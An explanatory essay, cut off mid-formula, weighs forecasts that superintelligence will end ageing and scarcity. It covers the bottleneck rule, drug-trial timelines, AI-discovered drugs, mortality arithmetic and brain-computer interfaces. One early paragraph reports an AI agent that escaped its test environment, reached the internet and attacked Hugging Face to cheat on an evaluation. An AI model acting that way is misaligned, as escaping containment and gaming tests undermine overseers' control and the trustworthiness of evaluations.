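# Superintelligence, Immortality and Abundance, and Whether Brain-Computer Interfaces Could Let Humans Keep Pace

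## What is promised, and the ideas needed to judge it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This excludes chess engines, which surpass people in only one domain, and systems that are only slightly better than the best specialists. Several heads of AI companies and some futurists expect superintelligence to end ageing and material want. Some of them also say that people could keep up by joining their minds to artificial ones through a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads or stimulates brain activity and connects it to a computer.

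Tim Urban explained in an essay on his blog, Wait But Why (2015), that an intellect could outdo people by speed or by quality. A machine that thinks the way a person does, but a million times faster, would get through a decade of human thought in about five minutes. But speed does not make up for lower quality. Urban's example is a chimpanzee, which could not work out how to assemble an intricate model with custom tools even if its brain ran thousands of times faster. Forecasts of long life and plenty tend to rely on both advantages without separating them. The difference matters in practice because faster thinking does not speed up a clinical trial, while better thinking might conceivably make one unnecessary.

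Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sets a higher standard, which is a robust guarantee that AI systems act towards what people "collectively really want over the long-term". His example of failure is the social media feed, which serves users' short-term preferences by overriding their long-term ones. Such a feed may do exactly what its owner intended, so it could meet the ordinary definition but not Altman's. He has also acknowledged a difficulty with "collectively". In a podcast interview quoted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he said the question always comes back to "aligned to whose values?"

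No AI system publicly available in late 2026 greatly exceeds people at virtually everything, but the best ones finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had defeated specialists for decades. They can also misbehave in sophisticated ways. In July 2026 an agent (a program that pursues a task through many steps without a person directing each one) broke out of its test environment, got onto the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. The agent ran on two OpenAI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Altman and Elon Musk declared that month that the singularity had begun. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed because the agent was still working on a task that people had set and OpenAI was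 able to shut it down.

### The promises

"Singularity" has meant different things to different forecasters. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used the word more hopefully, to mean a merger of people and machines. He expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and the merger to come around 2045. Altman's version is gradual, with "wonders" becoming routine one after another while daily life goes on. Because these forecasters disagree about what would count as a singularity, readers can conclude very little from announcements that it has arrived.

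Kurzweil has kept his predicted dates. The blogger Daniel S. Smith quotes Kurzweil's 2005 book as defining the singularity as an expansion of human intelligence "by a factor of trillions". *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil's summary of his 2024 sequel, puts the gain at a millionfold by 2045. There is no agreed unit of intelligence for measuring either gain. Kurzweil is more specific about the mechanism, saying that in the late 2030s robots the size of red blood cells will travel through the capillaries into the brain and link its top layer wirelessly to "digital neurons" in the cloud. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a startup whose planned brain interface would need no surgery.

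He bases his confidence on the falling price of computing. By his figures, an inflation-adjusted dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and now buys half a trillion, which is about 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every eighteen months. From this he infers that the next ten years will bring 175 years of progress at today's rate. But these figures measure only computation per dollar, so he needs separate arguments to show that cheaper computation will lead to longer lives or cheaper houses.

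On ageing, Kurzweil predicts that people who look after their health will reach longevity escape velocity between 2029 and 2035. This is the point at which medicine adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, gives his latest estimate as around 2032, and notes that he does not promise literal immortality, since accidents, violence and infections would still kill people. (Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made his own case for much faster medicine in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.)

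Urban's essay did much to bring these ideas to a general audience. He took from Bostrom the picture of a species on a balance beam, with extinction on one side and, on the other, permanent safety in which people have "conquered mortality". He argued that superintelligence would probably knock humanity off the beam one way or the other. Experts at the time were less stark. In a 2013 survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, which Urban also cites, several hundred AI researchers gave, on average, a 52% chance that human-level AI would have a good or extremely good outcome, 31% a bad or extremely bad one, and 17% a roughly neutral one. Urban was surprised that most of Kurzweil's critics agreed, more or less, that everything he forecast could happen if people got through the transition safely, which they considered the hard part.

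Altman's essay is mostly about abundance. He predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with those two and good governance "we can theoretically have anything else". He also says "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" might follow a breakthrough in materials science, and expects some people to "plug in" while many carry on much as before. He wrote about joining people to machines as early as 2017, in a post called *The Merge*. The phrase is now common in Silicon Valley. Vance uses the same title for a magazine story about the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, and explains the merge as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one.

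Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, makes the largest claims about wealth. Akram (2026), in *Elon Musk at Davos 2026*, records him telling the World Economic Forum that nearly free AI and ubiquitous robots would cause an economic explosion "truly beyond all precedent" and could eliminate poverty. He said output would equal the average productivity of a robot times the number of robots. Two months earlier, Fortune (2025) quoted his guess that in the long run "money will stop being relevant".

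Neuralink is his answer to a different worry. In the Axios interview *Elon Musk*, he compared humanity's prospects to those of the other primates, which people have pushed into small habitats and zoos, and said that humans must merge with machines to escape the threat. He wanted a "symbiosis with artificial intelligence", partly so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize it, and thought the technology was probably about a decade away. Roytburg (2026), *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that he described Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026. Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* quotes a more modest aim from the company's website, to "restore autonomy to those with unmet medical needs".

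In these forecasts, merging with AI is supposed to let people keep pace with it and also make it safe. Urban quotes Kurzweil's claim about safety, that AI "will reflect our values because it will be us". That is either an alternative to solving alignment from the outside or a way of assuming that somebody has already solved it.

### Possible, soon, and for whom

Each promise combines three claims: that physics and biology permit the result, that it could arrive by roughly the stated date, and that people would receive it. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others. In many arguments about superintelligence, one side defends the possibility while the other disputes the date.

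The argument that ageing can be stopped goes back at least to the physicist Richard Feynman. Urban quotes him as saying that biologists have found nothing that shows death to be inevitable, whereas physics shows perpetual motion to be impossible. Urban adds a comparison with a car, which would run for ever if a mechanic replaced every part as it wore out. This is a fair argument against treating ageing as a law of nature, but it doesn't show how or when ageing could be stopped. Gefen observes that most longevity research is still limited to cell studies, animal trials or preliminary human work, and that much of it concerns particular diseases of old age rather than rejuvenation. Even if a treatment worked, it would still be unclear how much it would cost and who could get it.

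Showing that material abundance is possible is the easy part, at least for energy. Kurzweil notes that the sunlight reaching the Earth exceeds human energy needs more than 10,000 times over. At Davos, Musk himself gave a reason to doubt that abundance will come quickly, warning that the industry would soon make "more chips than we can turn on" for lack of electricity. He has suggested a "universal high income" to distribute the wealth, but hasn't detailed how it would work. Altman treats distribution as a separate task. He wants developers to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". But this is a recommendation, and the abundance he forecasts could arrive even if nobody follows it.

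The brain-interface proposal has an extra complication, because the result has to be worth having compared with what the machines can do alone. Devices that connect brains to computers already exist. In January 2024 surgeons gave Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, the first Neuralink implant, and he can move a cursor with it. The claim that such a device could let a healthy person keep up with a superintelligence is much larger, so a predicted date for a device should not be read as the date when people could keep up.

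### The bottleneck rule

Questions about speed share a piece of arithmetic that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl made the argument about parallel computers in 1967, but it holds for any job with parts that take time.

Suppose a project takes one unit of time. AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest, 1 − *p*, as slow as it was. The new duration is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, and so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

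1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a research project takes ten years, and one of those years is waiting that nothing can shorten, so *p* is 0.9. If AI does the other nine years' work ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 years, a gain of a little over fivefold. At a hundred times faster it takes 1.09 years, and with an infinitely fast AI it still takes a year. **If a tenth of the work cannot go any faster, the whole project gains at most tenfold.** In general, if a share *a* of the work cannot go any faster, the gain is at most 1/*a*.

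Past a certain point, then, applying more intelligence to the fast part adds almost nothing to the overall speedup. In the example, making that part a thousand times faster instead of a hundred raises the overall speedup by about 8%. Halving the year of waiting, with the AI still at a hundredfold, would raise it from about 9 times to about 17 times.

Altman imagines doing a decade's worth of research "in a year, or a month". To fit the decade into a year, the steps that can't be sped up must take less than a year in total, and to fit it into a month, they must take less than a month. Kurzweil's 175 years of progress in ten is an average speed-up of 17.5, which requires such steps to make up less than about 6% of the original time. Whether these conditions hold is a factual question, and the answer may well differ between software, where an experiment can finish in minutes, and medicine, where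 a trial has to follow patients over time.

The rule is easy to overuse. It limits how much one project can be sped up, but not how many projects can run at once, and running a thousand side by side might be nearly as good. It also applies only if the steps in a project stay the same, and Kurzweil's hopes for medicine depend on changing them. He expects AI to simulate biology well enough to test billions of molecular sequences in a computer, so that slow laboratory work shrinks or disappears. If he is right, the limit rises, perhaps a lot. Faster computers alone don't establish that a simulation is accurate enough to replace the slow step, so Kurzweil needs to show that, and anyone who cites a bottleneck against him needs to show that the step is necessary.

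### Bits per second

The brain-interface proposal needs a different measure, since Musk's case for Neuralink rests largely on how slowly people communicate with computers. In August 2024, he said the long-term goal is to raise a person's capacity to communicate at high volume (Ma, 2024, *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*). The standard unit is the bit, which measures how much uncertainty a signal removes.

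A fair coin has two equally likely outcomes, and learning which one came up provides one bit of information. If someone tosses a coin every second and calls out the results, the listener receives one bit per second. With *n* equally likely outcomes, learning the result provides log₂ *n* bits, so doubling the number of outcomes adds one bit. Predictable signals carry less information. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten provides about 0.47 bits per toss on average, and a coin with two heads provides none.

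A keystroke works the same way. On a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar, a randomly chosen key carries log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. English text carries less because it is predictable. After "th" the next letter is probably "e", so a reader learns little from seeing it. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that a letter of ordinary English carries about one bit to a reader who knows the preceding text. Somebody typing 60 words a minute presses about five keys a second, which produces about 24 bits per second if the keys are random and about 5 if the text is English.

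This quantity, the information rate, differs from interface bandwidth, which is how much neural signal a device can record or stimulate. A high-definition video of a coin toss may take up millions of bits, but it gives only one bit of information to someone who just wants to know how the coin landed. Similarly, an implant could record from many thousands of brain cells and send large amounts of data to a computer without letting its user express thoughts any faster.

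## How faster research could become cures

A new medicine usually starts as a hypothesis about what drives a disease. Researchers choose a target, normally a protein whose activity they want to change, and look for a molecule that changes it. They test the molecule on cells and animals, then on people in three phases of trials. If it works well enough, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell it. This process can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to an estimate that Bilodeau cites in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026). AI could do some of the steps in a fraction of the time, but the length of others depends on how quickly cells divide or patients get worse.

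### What each step waits for

Choosing a drug target is mostly reading and finding patterns, so AI should make it far faster. A capable AI can compare everything published on a disease with the genetic records of people who have it, faster than any research group can. But it can't use measurements that nobody has made, and Daphne Koller, the founder of the AI drug company insitro, thinks those are what is missing. In *AI in Drug R&D*, Shaywitz (2026) reports her argument that people who expect AI to find cures in existing knowledge wrongly assume that scientists already understand human biology well enough. She says drug designers have become good at making drugs that fit a chosen target, but the target is often the wrong one.

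AI has helped most with finding candidate molecules. Programs can propose compounds that should bind to a given target, and a laboratory can then make and test them. But to become a drug, a molecule that binds, called a ligand, must also reach the right tissue at a sufficient dose without affecting other proteins or seriously harming the patient. Databases list more than a million ligands with known biological activity, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. Andreas Bender, Shaywitz and their colleagues explain the difference between ligands and drugs in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026).

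The next step is to run experiments on living things. Amodei writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that growing a cell culture typically takes days or weeks, an animal study takes months or more, and a study in people often takes years. AI can choose better experiments and direct robots to run them around the clock, but the cells and mice still grow at the same rate.

Human trials take longest. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reproduces the FDA's outline of them:

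| Phase | People | Purpose | Duration | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Safety and dose | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Early signs that it works; side effects | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 | Comparison with the alternative; safety at scale | 1–4 years | About 25–30% |

Multiplying the percentages gives about one success for every sixteen drugs that enter phase 1. AI can find suitable patients, choose hospitals and draft documents, and Shaywitz expects useful savings from all three. But doctors still have to treat people and follow them until the outcome is clear, and more computing doesn't make a neurodegenerative disease progress faster.

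After that, the regulator reviews the application, which AI can help write and check, and a factory has to make the drug in quantity. Amodei considers adoption less of an obstacle in medicine than in other fields, because doctors and patients generally use new medicines once they exist.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei predicts that once "powerful AI" exists, it will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He envisions a virtual biologist that designs experiments, invents methods and tells people and robots what to do, rather than just a tool for analysing other people's data.

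He doesn't think such a system could do everything at once. He expects extra intelligence to add little wherever something else is scarce, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes. He names five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints (such as laws, habits and clinical trial rules), and the laws of physics. He argues that, over time, intelligence will make it possible to get round most of these limits, but never the laws of physics.

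His optimism rests on the claim that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology. He estimates that they come about once a year and together account for more than half of all progress, usually by giving researchers a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks there could be ten times as many if there were more talented researchers. The same people tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Because most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could pursue many of them at once.

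He limits his estimate to a tenfold speedup because some experiments have to follow others. He is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, yet he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten. These views are consistent, even though the average rates are much the same, because an unavoidable delay rules out so much progress in a single year, while a huge number of parallel projects could still produce the larger total over the longer period.

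All of these numbers are guesses, as Amodei says himself. The CRISPR story shows that clever people overlooked something important for decades. His forecast depends on there being hundreds of similar oversights in today's journals, and we can't tell from one example how many there are.

Amodei has since stood by his picture of the technology. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated the earlier essay's definition of powerful AI. In a later interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two.

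Some critics consider the forecast too optimistic, and others consider it too cautious. The economist Tyler Cowen agreed with much of it, but wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) that human imperfections and legal and institutional constraints would slow progress more than Amodei thinks. Several commenters in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* found the essay too tame and asked why AI should stop at slightly above the best humans. One argued that AI would put many times more intellectual labour into a problem than civilization has ever spent on any topic, and that nobody can confidently rule out such an effort finding a way around a bottleneck. Another thought that humanlike robots alone could speed up physical experiments at least tenfold.

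Amodei anticipated this in a footnote. He expects AI to build better AI, but thinks this will affect science less than people imagine because the other limits will remain. The LessWrong critics are right that a clever enough approach may get around a bottleneck. But they still need to explain how that would work in medicine, where robots can run more laboratory experiments but can't make a patient's illness progress faster.

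### A worked example

Suppose a treatment needs four years of discovery and six years of trials. If AI does the discovery 100 times faster, those four years shrink to about two weeks, and the treatment arrives after 6.04 years instead of ten. Even instant discovery would save only another two weeks. The trials make up 60% of the original time, so the bottleneck rule caps the overall speedup at 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times.

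Halving the length of trials without speeding up discovery would save three years, almost as much as making discovery a hundred times faster. Doing both would cut the total from ten years to just over three. Cutting it to one year would require trials of about eleven and a half months, even with the faster discovery.

That is close to what Amodei assumes, since he thinks a drug that works really well could get from start to finish in about a year. His forecast therefore depends on trials as much as on discovery. The example follows a single drug, but trial length also matters for the whole field he is forecasting, because the next generation of drugs often depends on what researchers learned from trials of the last. If AI finds ten times as many good drugs and they all enter trials together, ten times as many come out six years later, but researchers still wait six years for the results.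 A decade has room for only one such round if trials take six years, but about nine if they take one year, well over the "few tries" that Amodei thinks a hard problem needs.

### Could trials shrink?

Amodei expects shorter trials mainly because better drugs are easier to test. He says much of the slowness comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects.

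A standard rule of thumb in statistics supports him. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a trial comparing two groups needs about 16/*d*² patients in each, where *d* is the average benefit divided by the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. A small effect (*d* = 0.2) requires 400 patients per group, while a large effect four times that size (*d* = 0.8) requires 25, a sixteenth as many.

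This reduces recruitment and cost, but it doesn't always shorten follow-up. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators cleared in nine months and, he thinks, could arguably have cleared in two. (In the US this was an emergency authorization, and full approval came later.) The pandemic helped, because enough unvaccinated volunteers were falling ill to show quickly whether a vaccine worked. A trial of a pill to prevent dementia in healthy sixty-year-olds wouldn't have that advantage, however well the pill worked.

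AI might also reduce the number of trials that fail. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a reply to Amodei in Asimov Press, relies on the distinction between this and making a trial faster, but fewer failures would still help a lot. When Shaywitz and his co-authors modelled equal improvements at different stages of development, raising the success rate in the clinic, especially around phase 2, helped most. On the FDA's figures, raising the phase 2 success rate from 33% to 66% would cut the number of drugs needed for each success from about sixteen to eight.

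So far AI has improved the odds mainly in phase 1. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues examined the pipelines of biotech companies built around AI. They found a success rate of 80–90% in phase 1, well above the industry's past rate, but only about 40% in phase 2, near the historical average. The phase 2 figure comes from a small sample. This pattern is what we would expect from Koller's complaint about locks and keys, because phase 1 mostly tests whether people can tolerate a molecule, and a drug aimed at the wrong target can easily pass. If those rates held and phase 3 success stayed at its usual rate, about one drug in eleven would succeed instead of one in sixteen.

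Few AI-derived drugs have results from later trials. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor to the drug industry, cites a 2026 analysis of 117 such drugs, of which only eight had completed phase 2. No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The closest may be zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug on which the FDA is due to decide in early 2027. AIAIAI.FYI notes that its discoverers used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, and people disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered. Other AI-derived drugs have failed. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS never got beyond an early trial. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that Recursion's drug for a neurovascular condition proved safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little sign of working.

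In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) compare this record with the more than $40 billion that venture capitalists have put into AI drug companies this decade. The most notable late-stage project they found is a phase 3 cancer trial by Moderna and Merck, in which AI chooses the targets in each patient's tumour. They see this more as help with decisions about individual patients than as a new way to develop drugs.

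Rentosertib is the best test to date, because AI both picked its target and designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs. The company took roughly 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for formal preclinical testing, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico says the first human tests began 30 months after the project started.

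*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the phase 2a trial. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* says that 71 patients in China received one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this measure rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo.

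This is an exciting result for a disease that normally only gets worse, but each group had only about 18 people. The placebo group's 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 116.1 mL to a gain of 75.6 mL, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, and the data on quality of life were largely inconclusive. The headline figure also comes from the best of three dosing groups, and picking the best of several small groups tends to exaggerate an effect.

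Xu and colleagues asked for longer and larger trials. Insilico has since started one, a phase 3 trial with 320 patients, according to IntuitionLabs. The first patient took the drug, rentosertib, in September 2026. Rentosertib was already in phase 1 trials in 2022, so human testing has lasted about four years, well over the 30 months before it, and the longest phase has just begun.

Researchers can also shorten a trial by measuring a surrogate endpoint, which changes sooner than the outcome patients care about and stands in for it. For example, they might measure tumour size instead of survival. But surrogates can be misleading. In the late 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, hoping to prevent sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then showed that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on placebo.

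AI could probably suggest many new surrogates. Shaywitz, who once worked on such measurements at Merck, stresses that the hard part is proving that the early signal predicts the later outcome, which requires observing both. Someone therefore has to wait for the later outcome at least once. Every later trial that uses the same surrogate benefits, including competitors' trials, so no single company has much reason to pay for the wait. Shaywitz suggests that disease foundations and public funders could step in. Stored samples and records from finished trials might also spare researchers some of the waiting.

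Simulating patients has the same difficulty. Amodei hopes that better animal and cell models, or even simulations, will predict what happens in people well enough to reduce the number of trial rounds. Kurzweil hopes for more. But researchers can only check a simulation's accuracy against real patients, and the diseases with the least progress tend to have the fewest good human measurements. Koller thinks that narrower models, each covering the biology relevant to one kind of disease, would be enough to make medicines. Researchers could use these models to discard bad candidates and choose doses long before anyone trusted the models to replace a phase 3 trial.

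If each drug has the FDA's one-in-sixteen chance of success, testing about 35 at once gives a 90% chance that at least one succeeds, in the time it would take to test one. This assumes that the drugs fail independently. But drugs aimed at the same wrong target fail together, and many companies pursue the same targets. By Koller's count, a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets. AI that found good new targets would help more than AI that designed another molecule for an old one.

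Parallel trials also compete for patients, hospitals and money. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor whom Primack and Rychlewski interviewed, fears that AI will speed up the statistics and paperwork but not the large job of setting up a trial and enrolling patients at hundreds or thousands of sites.

The remaining way to speed up cures is to change regulation. Amodei believes that bureaucracy adds unnecessary delay, and Robert Nelsen, another investor in the Axios article, also wants reform. David Siderovski, a pharmacologist who told Fortune that drug development takes ten years, pointed out that much of the slowness is deliberate, to make sure that drugs are safe and that they work. Both views can be right, and reform could remove queues and duplicated forms with little harm to anyone. It could also let companies sell drugs on thinner evidence, but then the wait to learn whether a drug is safe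 and works would come after approval, and the patients taking it would bear the risk.

Together, these measures could plausibly cut six years of trials to two or three for a drug with a large effect on a fast-moving disease. If discovery were also nearly instant, developing such a drug would be roughly three to five times faster overall. Trials would be much harder to shorten for slow diseases and for prevention, and hardest for ageing, which plays out over decades.

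### Diagnosis and mathematics

Some medical work, such as diagnosis, doesn't have to wait for a new drug. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system diagnosed 83% correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

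The comparison was fairer than in Microsoft's 2025 version, when 21 doctors had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues and solved 19.9% of the cases, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. This time doctors could look things up. Specialists still took no part, though they would normally handle such cases, as IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out. The study also used simulated cases and did not establish whether patients would do better. That is presumably one reason for the planned hospital study reported in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

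IT之家 adds that much of the improvement came from the underlying AI models, so diagnosis should keep getting better as the models improve. Better diagnosis could bring existing treatments to people sooner and put the right patients into trials, but it doesn't help someone whose disease is correctly diagnosed and has no treatment.

Mathematics has moved much faster than medicine. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians resolved between 1992 and 2025. The Quantum Insider reported in November 2026 that one research system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, on the third day of a run. The proof came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks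 every logical step.

Shaywitz thinks AI does best where it has enough relevant data, a clear objective, and feedback that is fast, cheap and trustworthy. In mathematics, a proof checker provides that kind of feedback, so an AI can fail thousands of times in a day and learn from each attempt. Under the bottleneck rule, the share of mathematical work that must wait for the physical world is close to zero. Drug development, by contrast, can take years and cost millions to produce a final result.

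The mathematical results make one part of Amodei's argument more believable. He assumed that AI would find ideas that specialists had missed for decades, and it now does. But a mathematician can check such an idea without waiting to see how patients respond. Even if an AI named the right drug for Alzheimer's disease tomorrow, doctors would still need years of trials to distinguish it from drugs that don't work.

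## What ending ageing would require, and how long people would then live

Ageing raises the risk of cancer, heart disease and dementia, so ending it would do far more than curing any one of them. *Beyond hallmarks of aging* quotes a widely used definition from a 2013 review by the biologist Carlos López-Otín and his colleagues, who describe ageing as a "progressive loss of physiological integrity" that impairs the body's functions and makes death more likely.

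That review listed nine "hallmarks" of ageing, and a 2023 update added three more. About half are forms of damage. DNA collects mutations, the protective caps on chromosomes shorten, proteins lose their shape, and the mitochondria that supply cells with energy work less well. Tissues run short of stem cells and accumulate senescent cells, which no longer divide but don't die, and send out inflammatory signals. The other hallmarks look more like lost regulation. The chemical marks that control which genes each cell uses (the epigenome) drift, and cells respond badly to nutrients and to each other and stop recycling their worn-out parts. Inflammation becomes chronic, and the bacteria in the gut fall out of balance.

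Some of these changes also protect people. As *Molecular Morbidity Score* explains, López-Otín's group separates hallmarks that always do harm from those that do harm only in some circumstances. Senescence belongs to the second group, because a damaged cell that stops dividing can't grow into a tumour. A drug that prevented senescence altogether might cause cancer.

Researchers disagree about whether ageing comes more from damage or from lost regulation. *Escape Velocity*, by the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004), sorts the damage into seven categories and proposes a repair therapy for each. The Harvard geneticist David Sinclair thinks ageing is largely a loss of epigenetic information, according to a post on a physician's blog, *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean* (Griffin, 2026). If de Grey is right, ending ageing will take at least seven successful therapies, whereas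 a single therapy might stop most of it if Sinclair is right.

Experiments on mice give Sinclair's side some support. Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller (2026) report in *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* that rapamycin gives mice nearly its full survival benefit even when they start it in late middle age. Researchers used to assume that a drug would have to be taken throughout adult life to extend it much, because damage builds up all that time. The result means that at least some of what kills old mice still responds to a drug late in life, though not necessarily all of it, and the treated mice still grow old and die.

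### Why curing one disease adds only a few years

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that an adult's risk of dying grows by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. The hazard, which is the chance that a person alive at the start of a year dies during it, doubles about every eight years:

hazard at age *x* = hazard at age 30 × 2^((*x* − 30)/8)

If the hazard at 30 is 1 in 2,000, a plausible figure for a rich country, the Gompertz law gives these values:

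| Age | Chance of dying within the year |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 54 | 1 in 250 |
| 70 | 1 in 62 |
| 86 | 1 in 16 |
| 102 | 1 in 4 |

On these figures, half of the people alive at 30 die by about 85.

Suppose doctors cure a disease that causes a quarter of deaths at every age, roughly cancer's share in rich countries. Everyone's risk of dying in a given year falls by a quarter. But that risk still doubles every eight years, so the cure delays each level of risk by 8 × log₂(4/3), or about 3.3 years. A 70-year-old then has the risk that a person of 66 or 67 had before the cure, and life expectancy rises by about three years.

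The same formula works for larger cures. Eliminating half of all deaths at every age adds about eight years, and eliminating nine-tenths of them adds about 27. (This assumes that the people whom a cure saves are otherwise as healthy as their contemporaries. If they are frailer, the gain is smaller.) **To extend life by centuries, medicine would have to stop the doubling itself.**

### How long people would live without ageing

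Suppose medicine does stop ageing, and everyone's risk of dying stays at 1 in 1,000 a year, the risk at about age 38 in the example above. The share of people still alive after *t* years is then 0.999^*t*, which is very close to e^(−*t*/1000). Half of them are dead after about 693 years (1,000 × ln 2). Mean remaining life is one divided by the yearly risk, or about 1,000 years.

The mean is higher than the median because a few people live extremely long lives. One in ten dies within about 105 years, and one in ten lives for more than 2,300. Because the risk of dying never rises with age, someone who has lived 700 years can still expect another 1,000 on average.

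Other estimates differ mainly in the risk of death they assume. Life.ru's *Учёный допустил увеличение продолжительности жизни до 1400 лет благодаря ИИ* (2026), which relays a Business Insider story, gives Bostrom's estimate of lifespan as 1,200 to 1,400 years if scientists can stop biological ageing. If that is the mean lifespan, it implies an annual risk of death between 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 1,400.

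"Immortality" in this debate therefore means freedom from ageing rather than from death. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes the writer Bryan Appleyard, who calls people free from ageing "medically immortal".

Safety would matter far more if people did not age. Halving the risk of death at every age today would add about eight years to life expectancy, but halving a constant risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would add 1,000 years. People with that much to lose might well take fewer risks. De Grey expects people to start avoiding dangerous but socially vital jobs before any treatment exists, as soon as they believe much longer lives are coming.

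How long people would live also depends on the age at which they stop ageing. If a treatment froze a 70-year-old's yearly risk of death at 1 in 62, that person would live another 62 years on average. To give older people the thousand-year life, doctors would have to reverse the ageing that had already happened.

### Longevity escape velocity

De Grey argued in 2004 that people already alive might live for centuries even if the first treatments were modest, because they would only need to survive until better ones arrived. He called the necessary pace of improvement "actuarial escape velocity", though most people now call it "longevity escape velocity".

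Let *e*(*x*, *t*) be the average number of years left to someone aged *x* in year *t*. Normally this number shrinks as a person gets older. At escape velocity it stops shrinking:

*e*(*x* + 1, *t* + 1) ≥ *e*(*x*, *t*)

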